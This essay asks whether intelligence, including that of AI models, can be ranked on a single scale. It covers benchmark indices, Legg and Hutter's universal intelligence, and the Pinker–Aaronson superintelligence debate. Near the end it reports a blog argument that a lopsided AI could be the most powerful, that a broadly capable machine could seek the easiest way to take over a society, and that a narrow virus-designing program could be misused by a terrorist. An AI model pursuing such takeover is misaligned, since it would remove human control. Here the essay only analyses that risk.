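A model's rank can depend on how much computing it puts into an answer, which users can adjust. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 at the next setting down. We therefore have to specify how much computing a model may use before we can rank it.

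### Why do scores rise together?

Much of the correlation comes from comparing models of different ages. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year on their scale, so a model from 2025 will usually beat one from 2023 at nearly everything. Coding and mathematical ability would therefore correlate across generations even if they were unrelated among models of the same generation, just as different kinds of strength correlate in a group that includes both boxers and grandmothers.

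Computing power is one cause of this growth. Ho and colleagues examined three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within each family shared the same training data and methods but were trained with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount to capability. This averaged about 0.39, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across families. Computing power therefore resembles muscle mass, because increasing it improves performance on many tasks at once. Better training methods added roughly another 0.3 a year.

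Training data would contribute to the correlation only if some developers had more or better data than others across many subjects. If every developer used exactly the same text, the text could not make one model better than another. It could still explain why the models' profiles have similar shapes, since models that learn mostly from writing are likely to be good at facts and language.

Developers also work towards the same tests. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model did best. A company that wants such a table has a reason to improve each score, even if improving one doesn't help with the others.

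Burnham describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both.

He takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be unnecessary if general improvement were enough. But training for one industry could still help with others.

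A result from Anthropic suggests the opposite. The company says that Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, including at tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. The Hindustan Times reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. If nothing similar was in its training data, a skill must have carried over from other tasks, but outsiders can't check what the data contained. Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow the general component, but he sees the same obstacle, because nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for a model.

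The answer affects what we can infer from a high score. If the correlation between capacities is deep, a model good at mathematics, code and law should also be good at a task nobody has tested. If it is contingent, we would first have to ask whether the developer had prepared the model for that task.

### The systems that are missing

These studies include almost no specialized systems. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a general ECI, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. Chess engines and programs that predict protein structures can't attempt most of the tests.

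| | Chess puzzles | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 10 | 60 |
| Language model B | 20 | 70 |
| Language model C | 30 | 80 |
| Language model D | 40 | 90 |
| Chess engine | 100 | none |

The two skills correlate perfectly among the four language models. If we include the engine and enter 0 for its missing score, the correlation becomes −0.8; if we leave the score blank, the calculation excludes the engine and the correlation stays at 1. Both figures are correct, but the perfect correlation describes only systems that can attempt both tests.

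AI capacities look more unified when we leave out specialist systems, much as strength looks more unified when we leave out distance running. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. A general factor among language models gives us no reason to expect a program like AlphaGo to have other abilities.

### From models to people

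Both of Alexander's kinds of comparison apply to language models. GPT-5 came after several more years of progress than GPT-4, so it is clearly more capable, much as Tyson is clearly stronger than the grandmother. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are more like Tyson and Schwarzenegger. Both are among the most capable models, but their developers trained them differently, so which is better depends on the task.

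Even when we can rank two models, we may not be able to put a person on the same scale. Epoch AI points out that the ECI reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, which may differ from how hard they are for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts chosen to be straightforward for people. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

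The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt. But when they had to answer all four prompts in a related group correctly on every attempt, they succeeded with only 85.8% of groups on average. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception. Models of this generation have also helped to prove difficult theorems. Someone who can count mugs reliably but can't follow those theorems would fit the models' scale badly, because no single value of *C* would predict both results.

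METR's task lengths use human time as a unit, but this doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the time measures the tasks and not the people. By the formula that Ho and colleagues found, GPT-4's capability corresponds to tasks that take skilled people about four minutes, and GPT-5's to tasks that take them about three hours. But a model that can do a three-hour programming job may still miscount the mugs.

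Ranking high among models doesn't guarantee that a model can do a person's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

Prunty and colleagues suggest comparing people and models more directly by having people answer samples of the same rated questions, which would give them profiles on the same eight dimensions. If people were much better than models at planning and at keeping track of hidden objects, the profiles would cross, and improving a model's factual knowledge would raise its average without changing that. The model would dominate a person only once it had caught up with them on its weakest dimensions.

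## Can a definition of intelligence supply a scale for every possible agent?

Every composite score so far began with a list of tests that somebody chose, and a different list would have favored different agents. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, instead define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their range includes every environment that a computer could simulate. In principle, their formula gives one number to anything that can act, such as a person, a fly or a chess engine.

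### A sum over all environments

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Achieving a goal means collecting reward. Legg and Hutter compare this with research on animals, where nobody can explain the task to the animal and experimenters guide it with food instead. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

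- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence" (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon).
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Here it runs from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program.
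- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The more complicated formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and success in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

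Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two levers gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The third is chess, which would actually take far more than three bits to describe. All the numbers are invented.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Person | Simple learner | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | 1 | 1/2 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0 |
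| Alternation | 2 | 1/4 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Here we no longer have to decide which number should stand for a missing capacity. The engine can't press a lever, so it collects nothing from the levers, just like an agent that always presses the wrong one.

Legg and Hutter's definition works better for programs than for animals. Its environments exchange symbols with the agent, so somebody would have to turn those symbols into lights, smells or sounds before a fish could respond to them. The fish's score would depend on how well that person did it.

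Even so, nobody seems to have made a better case for a complete ordering. Legg and Hutter base their weights on computation, which they consider more fundamental than the values of any culture or species. Their formula also ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, one that records which actions have been rewarded scores higher, and one that also remembers its last two moves scores higher still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, and suggest that human brains may be so specialized for human senses that a person would not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

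Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for an approximation that could serve as a practical test. The difficulty limits testing, but the ordering would be complete even if we could only estimate where each agent stands in it.

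### Which machine should measure simplicity?

The reference machine works like a programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in one word, while another needs pages of rules. Switching machines lengthens the shortest descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Each extra bit halves a weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

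Suppose a second machine describes chess in one bit, alternation in two and the levers in three. The person then scores 0.54, the chess engine 0.5 and the simple learner 0.2. The engine now ranks above the learner, although no agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can change the order of two agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine is simple. Eight years later, Hutter and a colleague showed how large it could be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine. They proved the following, where ε is any positive number, however small:

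- For any AIXI agent, there is another machine on which it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any agent that a computer could run, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the best possible. This includes an agent that does nothing.
- If rewards count only up to some fixed time, there is a machine on which all agents score the same.

One of their methods multiplies every weight in any acceptable set by 0.001, then adds 0.999 to the weight of one chosen environment. In the toy case, that environment could be chess, or an invented "first-move game" that gives the full reward to any agent whose first move matches the simple learner's and nothing to any other agent. Suppose neither the person nor the engine would make that move.

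| | Original weights | 0.999 on chess | 0.999 on the first-move game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.75 | 0.4004 | 0.0008 |
| Simple learner | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| Chess engine | 0.125 | 0.9991 | 0.0001 |

Each agent scores well below its best under at least one set of weights, and either of the weaker agents can come first. The last column is the most surprising, because the person beats the learner in all three original environments.

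The same trick can reverse the ranking of almost any two agents. If they would ever act differently in the same situation, we can build an environment that leads both to that situation, then rewards one agent's choice forever and never rewards the other's. If we give this environment enough weight, the agent it rewards ranks higher.

Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Einstein doesn't dominate a toddler, for example, because one of these environments rewards doing exactly what the toddler does. So although dominance ranked many pairs of agents when we compared them on ten sensible tests, it ranks none when we include every computable environment.

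These results don't show that sensible machines disagree much. Leike and Hutter call the machines in two of their main proofs "unnatural" and hope their results will help others find a natural one. They report that an earlier attempt to identify the most natural machines failed. We could require a machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same objection. Short translators also wouldn't necessarily prevent the trick, since shrinking every weight to about a thousandth of its previous value adds only ten bits to each of the old descriptions.

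### Letting the environments vote

We could avoid numerical weights by asking only which agent does better in each environment. Samuel Alexander, who is not the Scott Alexander of the Schwarzenegger analogy, treats environments as voters in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie.

With finitely many voters, Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory way of counting. There are infinitely many environments, however, and in 1972 the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that infinitely many voters can meet Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Their solution uses an *ultrafilter*, which we can think of as a list of the sets of voters that are able to win an election. The list must obey four rules:

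1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. If a set wins, so does any larger set that contains it.
3. If two sets win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning set.
4. For any set of voters, either that set wins or everyone outside it does.

These rules produce a complete ordering, because the environments divide into those where A does better, those where B does better and those where they tie, and exactly one of these three sets wins. The ordering also has no cycles. If the environments where A beats B form a winning set, and so do those where B beats C, then by the third rule the environments in both sets also form a winning set, and A beats C in all of them. Majority voting allows cycles like Condorcet's because it breaks this rule, since the voters who belong to both of two majorities may be a minority.

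The ultrafilter must be "free", which means that no single environment (a "dictator") determines every comparison. Samuel Alexander shows why a single environment would be a poor test. For any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes and repeats the moves the first agent made in that environment. The two earn the same reward there, so they would count as equally intelligent.

The method gives up a great deal in return:

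- The size of a lead no longer matters. Earning 10,000 more reward than a rival counts the same as earning 0.00001 more.
- Nobody can use it to compare two actual agents. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but they can also prove that nobody can produce a specific example of one.
- Different ultrafilters rank the same agents differently, so we still have to choose between them. Samuel Alexander sees this as an advantage, because each may represent a different kind of intelligence.
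- An agent that combines two others gains nothing. Imagine one that behaves like a chess engine in some environments and like a person in the rest. It ties exactly with either the engine or the person, even if it has the strengths of both.

If each environment has one vote, changing an agent's results in any finite number of environments also doesn't affect its rank under a free ultrafilter. If a finite set of environments could win the vote, the rules would force one of its members to win alone, which a free ultrafilter doesn't allow. The environments that don't affect rank could include every game, exam and job that anyone will ever face.

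Samuel Alexander says that his comparisons are purely theoretical and warns against applying them to people. They are appealing because he can prove things about them. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes the same approach because its results were too hard to prove for Legg and Hutter's measure. The method shows that a complete ordering based only on which agent does better in each environment is logically possible, but it is little help in deciding whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven.

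### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Some critics think mathematics rules out universal intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no problem-solving method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of these theorems in 1997.

For example, an agent might see two binary digits and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. After any first two digits, the third is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so every prediction rule, including "repeat the last digit" and "always guess 0", is right in exactly four of the eight.

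Equal weights would therefore give a complete ordering in which every rule ties. But suppose 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six sequences share the remaining half. "Repeat the last digit" is then right two thirds of the time, and "switch to the other digit" only one third. Legg and Hutter reply to the critics that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it weights environments unequally. They concede that a broader theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, though they knew of none.

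The theorems show that an agent can be better than others on average only if some problems count more. They don't determine which problems those are, so they neither support nor refute Legg and Hutter's weights. They also have no bearing on a comparison over a particular list of problems, such as the ones people face.

The word "general" can cause similar confusion. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly denied that general intelligence exists, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly defended the idea. If "general" means successful in every possible environment, nothing is generally intelligent, because some computable environments never give any agent a reward. If it means able to learn a wide range of tasks, people are far more general than a chess engine, though still specialized compared with agents one can imagine.

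### The same definition without the scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But they conclude that this capacity has a huge number of dimensions and that any single scale for it would be arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that to build such a scale, we would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on every type, and choose a formula to combine the results. One model built this way might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, equally plausible model that gave it a very different number. They think there is no principled way even to count the types, let alone weight them.

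In their view, using humans as the standard doesn't help. People treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. The standard also favors what humans do well. Apes are bad at spelling, but people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. People also achieve their goals in only a narrow range of places, and almost all our plans would fail immediately deep in the sea or at the center of a star.

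A scale might still be justified if one underlying ability explained success at all these tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of most people's cognition.

Their argument is strongest against anyone who wants a single correct set of weights. Legg and Hutter could answer that they have given a principled way to count and weight environments. But their method requires choosing a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much an agent's score depends on that choice.

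#### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how closely something's intelligence resembles ours instead of how intelligent it is. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it is like our own and "strange" if it isn't. Something can be outwardly familiar because it acts as we do, or inwardly familiar because processes like ours produce its behavior. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity.

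Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who "we" are. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and octopuses more than AI systems, since an octopus at least has to find food and a mate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this openly human-centred comparison to a ranking that is presented as objective but favours the skills we happen to value.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of strangeness is image recognition. A program that labels a picture correctly can get it badly wrong after researchers make changes too slight for people to notice. Critics take such errors as proof that the program never understood anything, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that these programs respond consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude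 that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it can do much else.

However, comparing how familiar agents' intelligence is to us can't replace comparing how intelligent they are. A chess beginner may find a grandmaster's intelligence less familiar than another beginner's, but can still see which of the two plays better.

### Do lopsided pairs survive?

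Even if no single set of weights is correct, we can follow Hájek and Rabinowicz and rank two agents whenever all reasonable weightings agree on their order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this approach when they say chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

In the toy case, suppose chess has a share *c* of the total weight and the levers and alternation split the rest equally. The person outscores the chess engine whenever

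0.92 × (1 − *c*) > 0.6 × *c*,

which means whenever *c* is below about 0.61. Someone who gives chess a tenth of the weight and someone who gives it half will disagree about the scores but not about the order. With a hundred sensible environments instead of three, chess would need an even more extravagant share to put the engine ahead.

Leike and Hutter's results limit how far this reply can go. If we allow every logically possible set of weights, some will favor a world that rewards exactly what the toddler does, and no agent will rank above another under all of them. To keep Einstein above the toddler, we have to exclude such weights as unreasonable. We can do so without defining the perfect reference machine, because an environment designed to reward one agent's moves doesn't measure how well that agent pursues goals in general. Many other cases are less clear. Giving underwater tasks half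 of the total weight would favor an octopus over a person, but giving them very little would also need a justification.

The reply therefore supports a partial ordering. That is less than Legg and Hutter wanted, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept it because they reject a single scale that ranks every pair of agents.

### One intelligence or many?

Oldenburg and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of intelligence realism, because adding up rewards from different environments presupposes that those rewards are comparable. Realists believe that we can rank different systems, that a single computational process makes them all intelligent, and that science can discover what that process is. Pluralists think there are many such processes, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed.

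The desert ant illustrates the disagreement. It finds its way home across bare ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which direction. In a forest full of obstacles, this method would fail and an animal that used landmarks would do better. A realist can say that both animals solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist answers that researchers impose the description "path planning" afterwards, and that the two animals never shared a problem.

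Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If every way of thinking that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realism also has difficulty with the ant, because the ant's method is excellent in one place and disastrous in another.

The formula doesn't require realism, since we can rank agents without believing in an essence of intelligence. Leike and Hutter take this view of AIXI, calling it a "relative theory of intelligence" because it depends on the choice of machine. Someone who accepts this has a scale for every agent, but must admit that others could reasonably use a different one.

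#### Agents in their settings

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, object that such a scale measures the wrong thing. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to the agent and its context together, not to the agent alone, just as a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not separately.

Barack and Jaegle imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to reach a museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns, but the street grid limits how lost he can get, and he still arrives. Notto makes the same trip with a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and, with no grid to guide him, can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the notebook and the street grid are part of the systems that navigate.

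One could object that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, yet carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle call this problem "profound". They answer that we should count as part of an agent what it needs for the particular kind of task, but not what it needs for every kind, such as the oxygen Otto breathes. But a fish needs water to swim but not to see, so this rule would count the water as part of the swimmer, and people call the fish a good swimmer, not the fish together with the lake.

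Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence is "incommensurable", because different agents face different tasks in different contexts. But they allow comparisons relative to a stated measure. For example, we can count how often Otto reaches the museum in a given time with and without a notebook, and say that he navigates more intelligently with it.

Legg and Hutter could reply that their formula already takes context into account, since each V(π, μ) describes one agent in one environment. The formula adds these values up over all environments, so the total doesn't depend on any particular context. But the total still depends on the weight given to each environment, and the weights determine how much it matters that Otto can find his way in Manhattan and Wotto can't in the woods.

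## Do claims about superhuman intelligence need a single scale?

People who forecast that AI will become more intelligent than humans often mean something narrower, such as that a machine will do scientific research better than any scientist, and we may not need a scale of intelligence to check that. Taken more broadly, these forecasts may seem to have no clear meaning if the order of two agents can change with the weight we give each environment. The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew this conclusion in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

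### An Einstein at a thousand times the speed

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange between the computer scientist Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. Pinker called it meaningless except in the sense of g, which he compared to horsepower, a real quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to build "better and better gadgets" but never an all-powerful mind, since nobody cares whether the best self-driving car is also a good babysitter.

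Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, and instead gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. If it started with what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added equally fast copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen, and Pinker himself. He thought such a group would soon do most of the world's important thinking, and that this would be enough to call its members superintelligent.

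Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was less successful in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Speeding him up would only produce the same advice sooner. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much with science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits more complex in the same time. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding promising theories, so it wouldn't have to search them all.

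The fast Einstein is a convincing example because he dominates the real one. He can give every answer that Einstein could, and he does better whenever time is short. But he doesn't dominate Beethoven, since a thousand years of practice might not make Einstein a great composer, so Aaronson needs the other geniuses to supply the abilities Einstein lacks. Speed also helps only a mind that is already capable. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* said he doesn't worry about chicken minds sped up a thousandfold.

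### Ratings and superpowers

The writer Sarah Constantin objected that Pinker himself defends the statistical validity of g. As Aaronson summarizes her argument in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, g sums up so much of people's test performance, and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, that it may measure something that would still make sense well beyond the highest human level, though not at godlike levels.

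Pinker answered that g describes differences among people, who all fall within a narrow range. He compared it to an athlete's total score in the pentathlon, or the overall rating *Consumer Reports* gives a car. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good suspension and sound systems, but an engineer can't learn from this how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

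He is right that we can't extrapolate IQ scores. IQ measures how far a person is from the average of a human population, usually with 15 points to a standard deviation. On a bell curve, only about one person in 75 billion would score above 200, so too few people are alive for such a score to mean much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped popularize the idea, seems to agree. A blogger's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), discusses his example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455, which is about 424 standard deviations above average. Bostrom pointed out that the AI might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

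But a future car could have a better engine, suspension and sound system than any car on sale today. Its designers wouldn't need a theory of overall car quality, and buyers could see that it was better without extending the magazine's rating scale. Likewise, a machine could outperform people at many kinds of thinking even if g has no meaning outside the human population. Constantin's question about g is therefore separate from whether such a machine is possible.

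Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which include flight, great strength and X-ray vision. We would recognize Superman if we met him, but that doesn't mean some advanced physiology produces all his powers, or that more steroids would give them to an athlete. Engineers build separate machines that fly, lift and see through walls.

Aaronson considered an idea coherent if we could recognize an example of it when we saw one. By this standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though presumably impossible, and a square circle is incoherent. He pointed out that Pinker now seemed to accept that we would recognize a superintelligence, so the only remaining question was whether one could exist. Pinker didn't think recognition was a good scientific test. He used "incoherent" to mean that the word "superintelligence" corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world.

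Aaronson's best reply was about computers. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why anybody would expect one device to play music, store books, order food and do difficult calculations, as if a single superpower produced all these abilities. The question would have been a sensible warning to engineers, who needed a century to build such a device, but it would not have shown that the device was impossible. Pinker's argument therefore counts against the belief that intelligence is a single substance, but it doesn't rule out a machine with many separate abilities, each better than ours.

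Aaronson asked what would happen once machines could do everything important much better than people. Pinker replied that even one such task can be extremely hard, and cited driving, where AI had not yet surpassed people despite huge investment. He also asked why anyone would build a machine that did everything, and compared the idea to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people once predicted. Burnham's "contingent" world, where customers want many abilities and developers work on each, suggests one possible reason. These disagreements are about engineering and economics.

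### Better than people at nearly everything

Forecasts about superhuman AI require different kinds of measurement.

| Claim | What we have to be able to measure |
|---|---|
| A machine is better than people at nearly every task | Who is ahead on each task |
| A machine is dangerous, or can replace researchers | How good it is at particular tasks |
| Machines will improve themselves faster and faster | How much each improvement speeds up the next |
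| A machine is as far above us as we are above chimpanzees | The size of gaps in intelligence |
| The intelligence of machines doubles every year | Intelligence on a scale with a true zero |

I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" belongs in the first row. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his definition, under which the machine far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is slightly less demanding. It requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills.

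*Machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, criticizes him for defining superintelligence as outperforming people in every intelligent capability without ever defining intelligence. The missing definition is less of a problem than it seems, because we can check whether a machine outperforms people in physics, composing and law without one.

Comparing the machine with the best human brains sets a very high standard. The machine would have to beat Einstein at physics, Beethoven at composing, and the best lawyer at law, though no person comes close to matching all three. A machine that did this in every field would rank above every person, however the fields were weighted. Bostrom's definition also doesn't rank superintelligences against one another. Two of them could each be better in different fields, much as Tyson and Schwarzenegger are strong in different ways, and both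 could still be far ahead of us.

The word "practically" allows exceptions, so someone has to decide which ones are acceptable. Counting fields doesn't help, because anyone can divide one field into many, as we saw with Yudkowsky and Soares's two thousand skills. Aaronson's phrase "everything important" avoids counting, but we still have to judge what is important. Few people would deny that a machine met the definition if it beat humans at everything except recognizing smells, but many would deny it if the exception were remembering what happened yesterday.

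Kelly's argument fails against this kind of claim, because one agent can be better than another on every dimension of intelligence, however many there are. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball. The job requires running, throwing and hitting, which are different skills, but every professional center fielder is vastly better at it than the reply's author because they are better at all three.

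A commenter on the reply objected that we know what skills a center fielder needs but don't have as good a list for intelligence. The objection has some force when two agents are close, because adding a skill to the list could change which of them seems better. It matters less when one is ahead on every skill anyone has thought of, though we might still have left out an important one.

Kelly also predicted that no single machine will ever outperform people at everything they do. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. He thinks the same will be true of minds, because engineers can't optimize every dimension together and an all-purpose machine will always lose to specialized ones. He may well be right, but an all-purpose machine only has to beat people to satisfy Bostrom's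 definition. It could lose to a chess engine and still beat every grandmaster.

### When particular abilities are enough

A machine can take over a person's job even if it can't ride a bicycle. Whether AI can replace researchers depends on how well it reads papers, designs experiments and writes code. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That prediction requires a way to measure technological progress, but not a single scale that ranks the intelligence of scientists, crows and chess engines.

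A narrow ability may also be dangerous. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* multiplies a machine's social, spatial and scientific scores to calculate its power. Suppose three designs would take the same effort to build.

| Profile | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

The most lopsided machine is also the most powerful, so the post's author suggests that the most dangerous AI might have only a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one kind. But these numbers are invented, and different ones would favor the first design. The author adds in the comments that a machine with many abilities can look for the easiest way to take over a society, while a narrow one has to succeed with its only method. Another commenter notes, however, that a person can supply what a narrow program lacks. A program that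 could only design viruses might be harmless alone but dangerous if a terrorist used it.

Bostrom also considers specific abilities when he discusses what a superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's page on his book, covers "Cognitive Superpowers", and the chapter summary lists programming AI as one of them. Bostrom uses the word that Pinker objects to, but he applies it to separate abilities.

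### How far above us?

A ranking of agents doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose we score a chimpanzee at 10, a person at 20 and a machine at 30, so that the gaps are equal. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the order but makes the gaps 300 and 500. To say that the machine is as far above the person as the person is above the chimpanzee, we need a reason to prefer the first set of scores, and a ranking alone can't provide one.

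Saying that one agent is "twice as intelligent" as another also requires a scale with a true zero. If we add 100 to each of the original scores, all the gaps stay the same, but the person no longer has twice the chimpanzee's score.

Aaronson compared two distances when he described superintelligence as being to von Neumann "as von Neumann was to an average person" in understanding and insight. We can imagine someone whose ideas von Neumann would find as hard to follow as most people found his, but the analogy is loose, and nobody has measured either distance. Scott Alexander is more careful in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He expects an AI that is smarter than people "in enough ways that the human:chimp comparison will feel appropriate". One could defend this claim without measuring distances by listing things the machine can do and no person can, just as people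 can write books and chimpanzees can't.

Kelly has a stronger case against claims about doubling. He wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence that AI doubles in intelligence at regular intervals, and that only the resources devoted to it were growing exponentially. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time, because each new level requires exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

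Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale. GPT-5's value on Ho and colleagues' scale is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but the scale has no true zero, so this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Task length in minutes does have a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful. By their formula, GPT-5 can complete tasks about 45 times longer than GPT-4 can, with a 50% success rate for both. The best models' capability rises by about the same amount each year on their scale, but the corresponding task lengths grow exponentially, roughly sevenfold a year.

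A forecaster can therefore say that the length of tasks AI can do is doubling, and Kelly's objection from 2017 no longer applies to that claim. But it doesn't follow that intelligence is doubling, because nobody has shown that a system that can do a six-hour job is twice as intelligent as one that can do a three-hour job.

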